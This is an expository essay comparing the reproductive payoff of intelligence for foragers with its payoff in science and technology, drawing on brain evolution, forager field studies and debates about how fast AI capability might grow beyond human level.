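# Returns to Intelligence: Reproductive Payoffs for Foragers and Payoffs in Science, Engineering and Strategy

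## What returns to intelligence means for a forager and for an engineer

Returns to intelligence are the benefits that follow when a person, group or machine becomes better at solving problems. An evolutionary biologist measures these benefits by surviving descendants, while an economist or engineer measures them by discoveries, machines and output, and a general by victories. The same person can do very well by one measure and poorly by another. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, helped found game theory and modern computing but had only one child.

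Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject practically important. Human evolution is the only long record of rising intelligence we can use to judge what a machine would gain by surpassing human intelligence, and people interpret that record in opposite ways.

Some people argue that because humans overtook the other apes quickly, a little more intelligence must bring enormous power. Similarly, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that gains in thinking did not require exponentially more evolution, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. A machine that could rebuild its own mind, which humans cannot do, might improve even faster. Much of the debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater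 ability and influence, relies on such comparisons. Richard Ngo examined the comparison critically in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* but still called it "intuitively compelling".

Others argue that if more intelligence were worth having, evolution would have supplied it, yet human brains stopped growing. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalyzed skull measurements from which an earlier team had inferred a recent shrinkage, and concluded, as quoted by ScienceAlert, that brain size "has been remarkably stable" for 300,000 years. The two teams disagree about shrinkage, but neither reports recent growth. James Miles extends the argument in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024). He claims that natural selection had nothing left to act on once language and shared ideas replaced kinship in holding human groups together, and that no naturally evolved mind anywhere can be much cleverer than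 ours. Miles does not apply this limit to AI, though people in online debates sometimes do.

Both inferences may confuse the reproductive payoff of intelligence with its technological payoff. Humans came to dominate the planet through technology and numbers, so their dominance is weak evidence of how many more children a slightly cleverer hunter raised. Brains stopped growing because of their benefits and drawbacks for survival and reproduction, and we can infer little from that about what cleverer people could have built. Miles himself accepts that aliens with minds like ours might be far ahead of us technologically. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects to the optimistic inference on the grounds that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at. The objection applies equally to the pessimistic inference.

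In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2008) faced the same problem with drugs and other means of improving human beings. They asked of any proposed improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" One of their answers is what they call value discordance, meaning that evolution selected designs by a different standard from the one we want to apply. We may therefore be able to improve a design by our own standard even if we could not have created it, just as a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW may well be able to turn one into a device for collecting rain.

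### The terms

A forager is a person who lives mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, as all humans did before farming. Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of surviving descendants, relative to others in the population. Because this is an expected value, the fact that von Neumann had one child is not reliable evidence of how a mind like his affects family size on average. Genes also spread through brothers, sisters and cousins, and biologists use the term inclusive fitness when they count those effects too.

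A marginal return is the extra payoff from one more small unit of something, while the total payoff comes from all of it. A forager without a brain would leave no descendants, so the brain's total payoff is all of the forager's reproductive success. But a forager with 2% more brain than the neighbours may leave no more descendants than they do. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, using the example of an air force. It needs both planes and pilots, and once the planes run out, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes analysing intelligence the same way, by asking what else a task needs and when that runs short.

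The fitness return to intelligence is the change in fitness from a small increase in intelligence. The technological return is the corresponding change in discoveries, designs or economic output, and the strategic return is the change in one's ability to win against opponents. Much of the difference between these marginal returns comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented them alone.

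### From resources to ability to payoff

Let *b* stand for investment in the brain: the tissue, the energy to run it, the years of childhood it takes to grow. That investment yields an ability to solve problems, *c*(*b*). Ability brings a fitness benefit, *F*(*c*). It also brings technological output, *V*(*c*, *K*, *N*), which depends in addition on the stock of knowledge *K* that the problem-solver can draw on and on the number *N* of people who use the result. With *K* and *N* fixed, a small increase in *b* changes the two payoffs at these rates:

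*dF/db* = *F*′(*c*) × *c*′(*b*)

*dV/db* = *∂V/∂c* × *c*′(*b*)

The factor *c*′(*b*) appears in both lines. It is the cognitive return, meaning the gain in problem-solving ability from more brain tissue, computing power or better design, excluding any payoff from that ability. *F*′(*c*) is the fitness return and *∂V/∂c* is the technological return, and the algebra does not link them. (A contest would need a further function that also includes the opponent's ability.) Treating ability as a single number *c* is a simplification, since tracking an antelope and designing a turbine draw on overlapping but different skills.

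A fossil skull is evidence, at best, about the product *F*′(*c*) × *c*′(*b*). If the product was small, the reason could be that extra tissue added little ability or that extra ability brought few extra children. The finding would carry over to technology only in the first case, and then only for minds built like brains, because a machine has its own version of *c*(*b*), with chips, electricity and programming in place of tissue. Yudkowsky separates the same two factors and concedes that we cannot tell from the limits on human head size which one was small.

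He illustrates how the fitness return can run out with a hunter who can already outwit the average deer and gains nothing from outwitting it by a wider margin. For the cognitive return, he imagines meals of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of labour, the first hot dog also takes one, and every further hot dog takes one more than the last, so nine meals take 54 units. If buns took no labour, the same 54 units would still make only nine meals, because the tenth hot dog takes ten units and the buns would free only nine. A brain with one part that takes a lot of resources to enlarge could be stuck in the same way, however much its other parts improved.

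People who say that intelligence has diminishing returns are often talking about different links. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, quoted in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, means that adding brain cells yields less and less, which concerns *c*(*b*). The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that ability itself has an upper bound, so that improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Noah Smith discusses this view in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026), along with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claim that elections and similar events involve so much chance that trained people already forecast them about as well as anything could. That claim concerns *V*, as does the one in *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings paper whose model has the returns to intelligence level off because acting on the world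 also takes physical equipment. Any of these claims may be right, but none is about how many children people have, so a flat fitness return would not be evidence for them without further argument.

Technological returns can be calculated with a model from the economist Benjamin Jones (2025). *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, in which slow tasks hold up fast ones. In the short run, a 1% rise in the machines' productivity speeds progress by *s*%, where *s* is the machines' share of research spending and can never exceed 1. As an illustration, if machines do half the tasks, start out exactly as cost-effective as people, and the bottlenecks are moderate (his parameter θ equals −1), a 10% improvement in the machines speeds research by about 5%. If the machines become a hundred times as cost-effective,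 research runs about 3.3 times as fast as before, but a further 10% improvement adds only about 0.9%. So technological returns can diminish too, for reasons unrelated to foragers' lives.

Anyone who argues from *F* to *V* therefore needs a bridging premise, an assumption that connects evidence about fitness to a conclusion about technology or power. One such premise is that whatever made extra intelligence useless to a forager would also make it useless to a laboratory. Its plausibility depends on how similar the two payoffs are.

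### Why the payoffs come apart

They differ first in who receives the benefit. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that human intelligence does a great deal for the fitness of groups, while natural selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less and "barely benefit at all from passing knowledge on to the next generation". A forager who works out how to leach the poison from a root and shows the whole camp also helps feed the neighbours' children. Ngo notes that the same holds for language, which is useless without a listener, who may never return the favour. In the discussion under Ngo's post, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah reduced the issue to whether a monkey with a mutation that gives it a little culture will have more children. Ngo had already pointed out in the post that many altruistic behaviours have overcome this sort of obstacle, for instance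 by starting among kin, where some of the benefit counts towards the giver's inclusive fitness. The obstacle therefore reduces the individual's share of the benefit, though not necessarily to zero, whereas *V* counts the whole benefit, whoever receives it.

Fitness is also a relative payoff, meaning that it depends on being better than rivals and vanishes if everyone improves equally. If every member of a population leaves twice as many descendants, no variant has spread at the expense of another. Much of human thinking may have evolved because it gave this kind of advantage, since Yudkowsky describes our brains as "mostly adapted to modeling and outwitting other humans". Strategic returns are relative too. Engineering output is absolute, because a bridge bears its load however good the neighbouring town's bridge is. The engineer's personal rewards can still be relative, since a patent or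 a professorship goes to whoever gets there ahead of the others.

Reach also matters, which is why *N* appears in *V*. Better eyesight helps only the person who has it, whereas a description of how to grind lenses can help anyone who reads it. Some knowledge is harder to pass on. Smith's example in Noahpinion is the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines depend on many small tricks spread among its employees, so neither a blueprint nor a defector could transfer the technique. For knowledge like this, *N* stays small for a long time, however much intelligence went into it.

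How long a benefit lasts also matters. Christiano points out that natural selection cannot favour a skill today for the benefit it will bring somebody's great-grandchildren. An idea, however, can stay useful for centuries and become part of the *K* that later inventors start from. Its survival depends on how accurately people copy it. If each learner has a 90% chance of acquiring a skill correctly, the chain of learners averages ten people; at 95% it averages twenty, because the expected length is one divided by the chance of failure. Ngo takes this point from experiments by Lewis and Laland. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* draws the strong conclusion that better brains mattered little in prehistory until culture could store what they learned, and mattered a great deal afterwards. On that view, human progress sped up because *K* changed, without a sudden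 jump in *c*.

Ability is useful only where there are problems for it to solve. If von Neumann had been born into a foraging band, he would have had no computers to design, though he might have been a somewhat better tracker than his cousins. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?* that very intelligent people probably gained large advantages only in the recent era of cheap energy, and that their tendency to have fewer children reduces their advantage even now. Researchers can test this conjecture against records of income and family size. Extra intelligence does not always help more in modern work than in foraging. An election forecaster may gain little from it, like a hunter who is already smarter than the deer.

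### A hunter and a toolmaker

An example with numbers makes the gap easier to see. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any field study.

In a camp of foragers, every hunter brings home 100 units of food, keeps 40 for the household, gives away 60, and receives 60 from the other hunters. One of them becomes clever enough to catch 10% more. The household keeps 40% of the extra ten units, so its food goes from 100 units to 104. Suppose that the number of surviving children rises by a quarter of the proportional rise in household food. Then 4% more food means 1% more children:

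10% × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1%

If a typical household raises three children to adulthood, this comes to one additional child for every 33 such hunters, too few for anyone in the camp to notice. It is still a respectable advantage over evolutionary time. If children inherit the improvement, the ratio of people who have it to people who don't doubles in about 70 generations. But most such mutations disappear by bad luck before they become common. *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, by the anthropologist John Hawks, gives the rule that a new mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its fitness advantage. That chance is 2% here, so 98 in 100 such mutations are lost.

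If every hunter in the camp improves by 10% and game does not run short, each household keeps 44 units and receives 66. Its food rises by the full 10%, and it raises 2.5% more children. Every household does better than the lone clever hunter's did, but none has an advantage over its neighbours, so selection within the camp no longer favours the skill even though the skill is now doing the most good.

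If an engineer makes a tool 10% better, a million people use it, and their output rises in proportion, the improvement adds as much as 100,000 more users of the old tool would have produced. In an isolated camp of 25 people, the same improvement would have added the work of two and a half people. The inventor could be equally clever in both cases, since the 40,000-fold difference comes entirely from the number of users, *N*. The invention may not increase the engineer's reproductive fitness. The engineer may have no more children because of it, and could have fewer if the years spent on it would otherwise have gone to a family.

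The 100,000 users' worth of output is still a total payoff. To work out the technological return, we also need to know how much additional intelligence the invention required and what would have happened without this engineer. If a competitor would have found the same improvement twelve months later, the engineer contributed only one year of the extra output. A slightly cleverer engineer who found it a few months sooner would have added only those months of extra output.

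## What natural selection reveals about the value of intelligence

The hunter and the engineer in these examples could have been born with identical brains. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, which left natural selection little time to produce a separate kind of mind for engineers, so the brain that designs turbines must have evolved among foragers. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that selection could not have produced this brain. His objection rested on the theory itself, in which selection improves an animal only enough to survive its rivals and cannot prepare an organ for uses thousands of years ahead.

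Wallace put the ratio of brain sizes among apes, the peoples he called savages, and Europeans at 10 to 26 to 32. Yet he thought a good mathematician had more than a thousand times the mathematical ability of someone who counted only to three or five. He concluded that foragers had brains capable of mathematics but never used them for it or anything similar, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough. Because the extra capacity became useful much later, he inferred that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution, as breeders had guided that of the Guernsey cow's ancestors.

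His picture of foragers' minds was racist and false. He wrote that their languages had no words for abstract ideas, that they could not plan beyond their simplest needs, and that they hunted with no more ingenuity than jaguars and wolves. Part of the puzzle does not depend on these claims. Knowing calculus would not have helped foragers feed their children, but people from any society can learn it.

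### Reasoning as a way to get food

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), replied that intelligence had plainly been useful. People had invented weapons, traps and canoes, and had learned to make fire, which made tough roots digestible and poisonous ones safe. He attributed these advances to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, and said he could not understand Wallace's position. His examples are good evidence that the human brain had a large total benefit, but they do not show that slightly more intelligent people raised more children than others in a camp where everyone already knew how to cook roots.

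*The Cognitive Niche*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), goes further towards explaining the marginal return. The cognitive niche, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, is a way of living that relies on cooperation and on working out causes and effects. Almost every food except fruit is part of an organism that is harmed by being eaten, so animals have evolved speed and armour, and plants have evolved poisons. These defences change over many generations, while a person can devise a way around them in an afternoon. A hunter who gains nothing from getting better at outwitting deer may still gain from working out how to catch other prey.

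Pinker's example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who watched the Yanomamö of Amazonia hunt armadillos. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They burned crust from an old termite nest there, fanned the smoke inside, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. Then they listened at the ground and dug. After several empty holes, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it so the others could hear where the knot was. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it on the ground above the burrow to mark the distance. They dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

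Tracking takes similar reasoning. *Tracking Science* (Liebenberg, 2013), which draws on long periods of hunting with trackers in the Kalahari, distinguishes two ways of working. In systematic tracking, hunters follow one sign after another and rely on generalisations from experience, for example that only porcupines leave prints of a certain shape. In speculative tracking, they form a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, predict where it went, and look for signs only there. If they find none, they revise the hypothesis. One master tracker, !Nam!kabe Molote, saw from trampled ground where a wildebeest had slept. He followed its morning tracks until he came to older prints of the same animal, made on several different days, and concluded that this was its feeding ground. Since it was about midday, he expected the wildebeest to be resting in shade close by, and he found it under a tree.

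Liebenberg concludes that tracking fundamentally requires the same intellectual abilities as physics, where researchers also explain visible traces by things they cannot see. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2015) accepts much of his account of hunting but rightly calls this conclusion "very debatable". Two activities can share a logical form without drawing equally on the same abilities, and Liebenberg (2026), in *The CyberTracker Story*, still lists the claim that the reasoning is the same as one that needs to be shown. One test would be to compare how well skilled and unskilled trackers learn physics.

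The dates also fit poorly with the idea that tracking helped enlarge the brain. Liebenberg dates the earliest direct evidence of speculative tracking to about 70,000 years ago, around the time of the oldest known bows and arrows. If Villmoare and Grabowski are right that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years, the brain had stopped growing long before then. Tracking leaves few remains, so the skill may be far older than the evidence for it. But even if tracking had no part in enlarging the brain, Wallace's claim that foragers hardly needed to think is still wrong.

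Selection favours a hunter's ability to work things out only if the hunter or the hunter's relatives benefit from it. Pinker points out that knowledge is unusual because people can give it away and still have it. Explaining a trick takes a few seconds, and the listener may repay it with meat or help. In the earlier example, the clever hunter's household kept 40% of the extra food. If the neighbours repaid a third of what they received, the household would end up with 60%, and its advantage would rise from 1% to 1.5%. Language could therefore raise the fitness return to a discovery if people repay one another.

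### Old abilities in new uses

None of this explains mathematics directly. Pinker argues that people do abstract work by reusing abilities that evolved for dealing with objects, forces and other people. Everyday speech has traces of this. We say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance goes to Fred and a meeting goes from 3:00 to 4:00. Children invent such extensions themselves, as in "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", where "behind" means "after". The reuse works because some of the logic carries over. A coat that Michael has given to Lisa is no longer his, just as an object that has moved is no longer in its old place. A position can also represent the value of a variable, and a push can represent any cause, which provides two basic elements of scientific thinking.

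In experiments, people reasoning about space find it harder to think about time or possession at the same moment, which supports the idea that these subjects share mental machinery. The experiments don't show that this machinery is sufficient for calculus. Pinker observes that abstract reasoning does not come easily to anyone. In most times and places people have had exact words only for "one", "two" and "many", and untaught ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. Mathematics takes years of teaching, along with symbols and methods that other people spent centuries inventing, so the brain is not the ready-made instrument for it that Wallace imagined.

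Alexander Krauss (2023), in *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation*, argues that people have always observed, solved problems and experimented, and that science uses these abilities more systematically. He lists nine preconditions for science, including writing and mathematics, political stability, and new instruments such as the telescope. Not all the societies that met the first eight around 1500 built modern science. Krauss treats these societies as a kind of natural experiment, but they are too few and differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. His account still fits the distinction between ability *c* and accumulated knowledge *K*, in which the technological return can rise enormously while ability stays the same.

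Wallace was right that mathematics did not help early foragers have more children, but he mistakenly concluded that our ability to do it required a designer. An ability can evolve because it has one benefit and later turn out to have another.

Genetics can partly test these explanations. Pinker predicted that genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or social life would carry statistical marks of past selection, and he cited early evidence for two of them: *FOXP2*, which affects speech, and *ASPM*, which affects brain size. Such marks can show that a version of a gene was advantageous, but not how much it added to people's thinking or what they did with it. The test is also indirect. According to *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution* (2018), there is no direct evidence of how higher mental abilities evolved, and researchers have to rely on the objects people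 left behind.

### Intelligence as display

Some researchers doubt that the benefits of finding food and cooperating are enough to explain human intelligence. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (Worden, 2022) argues that human language is far better than foraging required. People know up to 50,000 words and take turns in conversation within about a fifth of a second, while hunting and gathering take minutes or hours. Worden suggests that early language helped people collaborate, and that its later refinements displayed intelligence, which won status and mates. Sexual selection often exaggerates a trait well beyond its practical use.

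Worden also points out that for most of the past two million years the human population had only about 10,000 breeding members, and asks why it stayed so small if language helped survival so much. This is weak evidence against such a benefit, because fitness is relative. When food limits a population, the descendants of better foragers can replace everyone else without the total rising. A small, stable population is therefore compatible with strong selection for intelligence, whether through hunting or courtship.

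The linguist Ted Briscoe objected to Geoffrey Miller's earlier version of the theory. He argued that its supporters would have to show that large vocabularies do not help people communicate and would not have evolved in any other way. Worden answers that communicating well is what makes the display impressive. That may be true, but it makes the display hard to distinguish from a trait that evolved because it was useful. Pinker considers runaway sexual selection an unnecessary explanation, given the practical advantages of reasoning and language. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports that males with genes for larger brains also tend to have genes for more pronounced sexual traits. This correlation would still exist if females chose such males for their appearance alone.

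### The point at which a larger brain stops paying

Wallace assumed that selection enlarges an organ until it meets its owner's needs. In fact selection stops enlarging it when a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Let *C*(*b*), with a capital *C*, be the fitness cost of a brain of size *b*: the surviving children that its owner forgoes because of the energy it uses, the difficulty of giving birth to large heads, and the long childhood. Net fitness is then

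*W*(*b*) = *F*(*c*(*b*)) − *C*(*b*)

At the best brain size, a small change in *b* makes no difference to *W*, so its rate of change is zero:

*F*′(*c*) × *c*′(*b*) = *C*′(*b*)

The left side is the benefit of a little more brain, and the right side is its cost. If the benefit is greater, selection favours larger brains, and if the cost is greater, it favours smaller ones. (For the balance to be stable, the cost must overtake the benefit as the brain grows beyond this size.)

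The hunter from the earlier example catches 10% more food and as a result raises 1% more children. Suppose now that this improvement requires extra brain tissue, and that the tissue reduces the number of surviving children by 1%. The net return is zero:

1% − 1% = 0

The mutation still helps the hunter bring home ten more units of food than before, six of which the neighbours eat, but it has lost its selective advantage. Without the drawback, it had a 2% chance of spreading through the population. Now it can spread only by luck, and the chance is one in a million in a population of 500,000 where everyone carries two copies of each gene.

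A halt in brain growth is evidence that the reproductive benefit and harm of additional brain tissue balance, but it doesn't show how large they are. Both could be 10%, or both could be a hundredth of 1%. To learn the size of the benefit, we would have to measure the harm, which comes partly from the brain's high energy use, about a fifth of the body's total. If the last gram of tissue greatly reduced the number of children people had, it must also have increased that number by about as much.

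Selection can also stop increasing intelligence when everyone would still gain from more of it. If all the hunters in the camp had the larger brain and game did not run short, each household would raise 2.5% more children because of the extra food and 1% fewer because of the extra brain tissue, a net gain of 1.5%. Selection within the camp cannot produce this result, because a single hunter with the larger brain would bear the full loss but receive only part of the benefit. But when people compete for mates or status, one person's gain is another's loss, so selection can favor intelligence that leaves the group no better off.

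Experiments on guppies make it less likely that brains stopped growing because no mutations for larger ones were available. Researchers selected the offspring of parents with unusually large or small brains for their body length. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after only two generations, so the genetic variation already existed. Human brains also vary in size, and Yudkowsky notes that one 25% larger than average is within the existing range.

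The same guppies show both a drawback and a benefit of larger brains. Lines with larger brains had smaller guts, as Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) describe in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, but large-brained females did better in a learning task. Healy and Rowe disputed that larger brains were the reason, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In other experiments, larger-brained fish were better at finding their way and at surviving among predators. Yet *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no such advantage in a test where the rewarded colour kept switching and a fish could do better by learning the pattern. A larger brain evidently improves some abilities more than others.

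A shrinking brain would not mean that intelligence had become less valuable. In *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, Hawks (2011) concluded that brains had shrunk over the past 10,000 years by more than changes in body size would predict, and suggested that poorer nutrition or limits on growth might be responsible. Villmoare and Grabowski dispute that such shrinkage occurred. If it did occur, and the reason was that scarce food made the energy brain tissue needs harder to supply, selection would have removed the least useful tissue first and stopped once the remaining tissue was useful enough to justify the energy it used. The marginal benefit of brain tissue would then have been greater after the shrinkage than before it.

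### What the growth of the brain implies

If the halt in brain growth shows only a balance, the millions of years of growth before it may be more informative. Yudkowsky considers a mutation that lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth very little, selection would favour the energy saving and the brain would shrink. But human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, even as their internal organisation presumably improved, so he infers that the returns to intelligence were not diminishing sharply. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

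How sharply is sharply? Suppose an improvement in design multiplies the useful work of every gram of brain by *e*, and each gram has the same fitness cost as before. Let *x* = *e* × *b* be the effective amount of brain. The best size then depends on how the benefit rises with *x*:

| Benefit of effective brain | Best brain size when efficiency doubles |
|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of *x* | Doubles |
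| Rises with the logarithm of *x* | Stays the same |
| Approaches a ceiling, as 1 − 1/*x* does | Shrinks by 29% |

All three benefits have diminishing returns. Growth in response to better design rules out the logarithm and anything that flattens faster, but many curves that flatten more gently, such as the square root, remain possible.

The inference depends on better design having caused the growth in brain size. If food became richer or births became safer, each gram of brain would have been less of a burden, and the best size would have increased for all three curves, including the one with a ceiling. Pinker lists meat among the things that may have helped early humans support large brains. New problems, cleverer rivals or more knowledge to learn could also have raised the benefit of a larger brain. Yudkowsky has good reason to think that design improved, since enlarging an ape's brain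 would probably not have been enough to produce a human, but the fossils do not show how much of the growth came from better design and how much from these other causes.

Another difficulty is that hominin brains may have expanded without direct selection for brain size or skill. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) models a population of females who use their skills to obtain energy and divide it among brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Their fertility depends on their number of mature ovarian follicles. Even without direct selection for brain size or skill, adult brains in the simulation grow from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, close to the size in modern women. They grow because the mutations that enlarge them also tend to produce more follicles later in life. This happens when food is hard to obtain and further learning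 keeps bringing benefits, possibly because culture supplies more to learn. An earlier study had concluded that selection for brain size must have driven the growth.

"Direct selection" has a narrow meaning here. In the model, a larger brain allows more skill, which brings in more energy for reproduction. *F*′(*c*) × *c*′(*b*) measures that whole chain, so the model is compatible with a substantial fitness return to intelligence. But it undermines attempts to infer the size of that return from the growth of the brain. The model produces brains the size of those of *Homo erectus*, Neanderthals or modern humans by changing the kinds of problems people face and how far learning keeps adding to skill, while fertility is rewarded in the same way throughout.

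*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares the model with fossils. The model reaches the right adult sizes for six human species, though sometimes by unlikely routes. Neanderthal-sized brains appear too early, and the brains of *Homo habilis* swing between 400 grams and almost 1,000 grams before settling. Twelve of the model's 26 parameters come from measurements, and the researchers adjusted several of the others until the results fitted. The model's assumptions about how tissue uses energy also make adult skill proportional to brain mass, so each extra gram of brain adds the same amount of skill. Any diminishing return therefore comes from how much food a given level of skill can obtain. A good match with the fossils cannot confirm that skill is proportional to brain mass, because a model in which extra tissue added less and less skill, but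 skill brought in more food, might match them equally well.

### How an improvement spreads

Yudkowsky also uses the mathematics of single mutations. As with the hunter's mutation, the chance of spreading is about twice the fitness advantage, *s*. A mutation that succeeds takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through the population, where *N* is here the population size. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + *s*. The ratio starts near 1/*N*, with one carrier, and ends near *N*, with one non-carrier, so it has to grow by a factor of *N*². At a growth rate of *s*, that takes about ln(*N*²)/*s*, or 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, generations.

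For a population of 500,000 and an advantage of 3%:

2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 = 2 × 13.12 / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations

At 25 years per generation, this takes about 22,000 years, and 94 out of 100 such mutations disappear first. If the advantage is only 0.1%, a mutation takes about 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years, to spread through the population, and 998 out of 1,000 disappear first.

From this Yudkowsky argues that the mutations behind human intelligence cannot have had steadily shrinking benefits, because evolution would then have nearly stopped. The argument works best for new mutations, which have to spread from a single person to everyone. Much evolution instead shifts the frequencies of variants that many individuals already carry. Breeding changed the guppies' brains this way in two generations, which is far too fast for new mutations. When hundreds of common variants each affect a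 trait slightly, small shifts in all their frequencies can change the trait's average considerably, even if each variant provides very little benefit. The formulas therefore imply a lower minimum value for intelligence than they seem to.

They also measure only the net effect on fitness. A mutation that helps people digest milk and one that helps them plan a hunt will spread equally fast if each gives a 3% fitness advantage, so the speed doesn't show how much a mutation raised intelligence.

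### Outsized prizes for small differences

Sexual selection can greatly widen this gap between fitness and ability. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone tries to mate with whoever seems smartest, even by a little, a tiny mental improvement can lead to a disproportionate number of children.

For example, suppose a camp has ten equally clever men, and the one who seems cleverest will father one extra child. Each has a 10% chance of being that man. One of them then becomes 1% more able, and because the others are so evenly matched, his chance rises to 40%. He can expect an additional 0.3 of a child, which is 10% of a family of three. If the same 1% had only improved his hunting, it would have increased his family by 0.1%:

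1% × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1%

Competition for mates has made the fitness return a hundred times as large, although he is no better at solving problems. If his nine rivals also improve by 1%, his chance falls back to 10%.

In Yudkowsky's contrasting example, a machine works on protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and being slightly better brings no outsized prize of this kind. He accepts that we should discount the evolutionary evidence to the extent that such prizes drove human brain evolution, though he considers it far-fetched that they explain most of it. The disagreement between Worden and Pinker suggests that nobody yet knows how large the discount should be. Food sharing has the opposite effect, since it gives much of the benefit of a real improvement to other people's children. A fitness return can thus overstate or understate the value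 of better problem-solving, depending on how people share and compete.

### What carries over to technology

The fitness return *F*′(*c*) depends on how a camp divides its meat, whom people choose as mates and how many children survive. None of these determines whether a cleverer engineer builds a better turbine. The cognitive return *c*′(*b*) is more likely to carry over to fields like engineering, but fossils are evidence only about the product of the two returns.

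Suppose we knew that 1% more brain had given our ancestors 0.1% more children, leaving aside the drawbacks of a larger brain. The extra tissue might have made them 1% better at solving problems, with that improvement producing only 0.1% more children, as in the hunter's household. Or it might have made them only 0.1% better at solving problems, with the number of children rising in proportion. Selection would have had the same effect in both cases, and the skulls would look the same. But for an engineer whose output rises in proportion to ability, the extra tissue would raise output by 1% in the first case and only 0.1% in the second.

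Separating the two requires measuring ability itself, as the learning tests on guppies did. In humans, Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and scores on intelligence tests, so differences in size statistically account for about 9% of the variance in scores. Childhood nutrition and disease could affect both. He adds that von Neumann does not seem to have needed a brain even twice the average size, so most of what set him apart must have come from something other than brain size.

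Yudkowsky concludes that a great increase in ability does not always require a hundredfold increase in hardware, because humans can do far more than other apes with a brain only about four times as large. This argument does not depend on fitness and is evidence about the cognitive return, though the evidence is weaker if much of the human advantage was a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge.

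Even a precise value of *c*′(*b*) would describe brains, which improve through mutations, and even helpful mutations usually die out. Yudkowsky compares this with a car industry in which every 2% improvement to an engine has only a 4% chance of being adopted and takes a thousand generations to spread. Computer designers can copy a successful change at once. Researchers can also enlarge an artificial neural network and measure how much it improves, an experiment nobody can perform on human ancestors. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite the improvement of artificial networks with size as one reason to believe that larger brains made our ancestors cleverer.

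## Field studies of skill, knowledge and reproduction

Nobody can watch a fossil hunter work or count that hunter's children, but anthropologists can do both with living foragers. They weigh the food people bring back to camp, record who eats it, and return years later to see how many children each person has raised. These measurements cover different links in one chain. Ability makes a person a more skilled hunter, skill brings in food, and food leads to surviving children, either by feeding them or by winning the hunter friends and a spouse. If *S* is skill and *H* is the harvest, the fitness return through hunting is the product of the links:

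*F*′(*c*) = *dS/dc* × *dH/dS* × *dF/dH*

If any one link is weak, the product is small. Ability may also help people in ways unrelated to food, which the product leaves out.

### How much hunters differ

Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, assembled 23,747 hunting records from 1,821 people at 40 sites, from the Canadian Arctic to the Australian desert. Most of the hunters were men. Skill cannot be observed directly, so the researchers inferred it from catches, after allowing for the length of each trip and for helpers, dogs and guns. They assumed that skill at age *x* combines something that builds up with something that wears out:

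*S*(*x*) = (1 − *e*^(−*kx*))^*b* × *e*^(−*mx*)

Here *k* is the rate of improvement, *m* is the rate of decline, and *b* sets how much the first part matters. Both rates could differ between hunters.

The average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but he already has 89% of his maximum at 18, falls below that level again only after 56, and may still have two-thirds of his maximum at 80. Skill peaks at about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea, at 37 among the Aché of Paraguay, and at 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. Within the same community, some adults have half the skill of others, and the differences are wider late in life than early. If greater skill leads to more children, there is plenty of variation for selection to act on.

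The Aché supplied about 60% of all the records, while one site supplied only six trips by two people, so the estimates are much more reliable for some places than for others. The estimates could also understate differences in hunting skill. If poor hunters go out only on promising days and good hunters go out in all conditions, their catches will differ less than their skill does.

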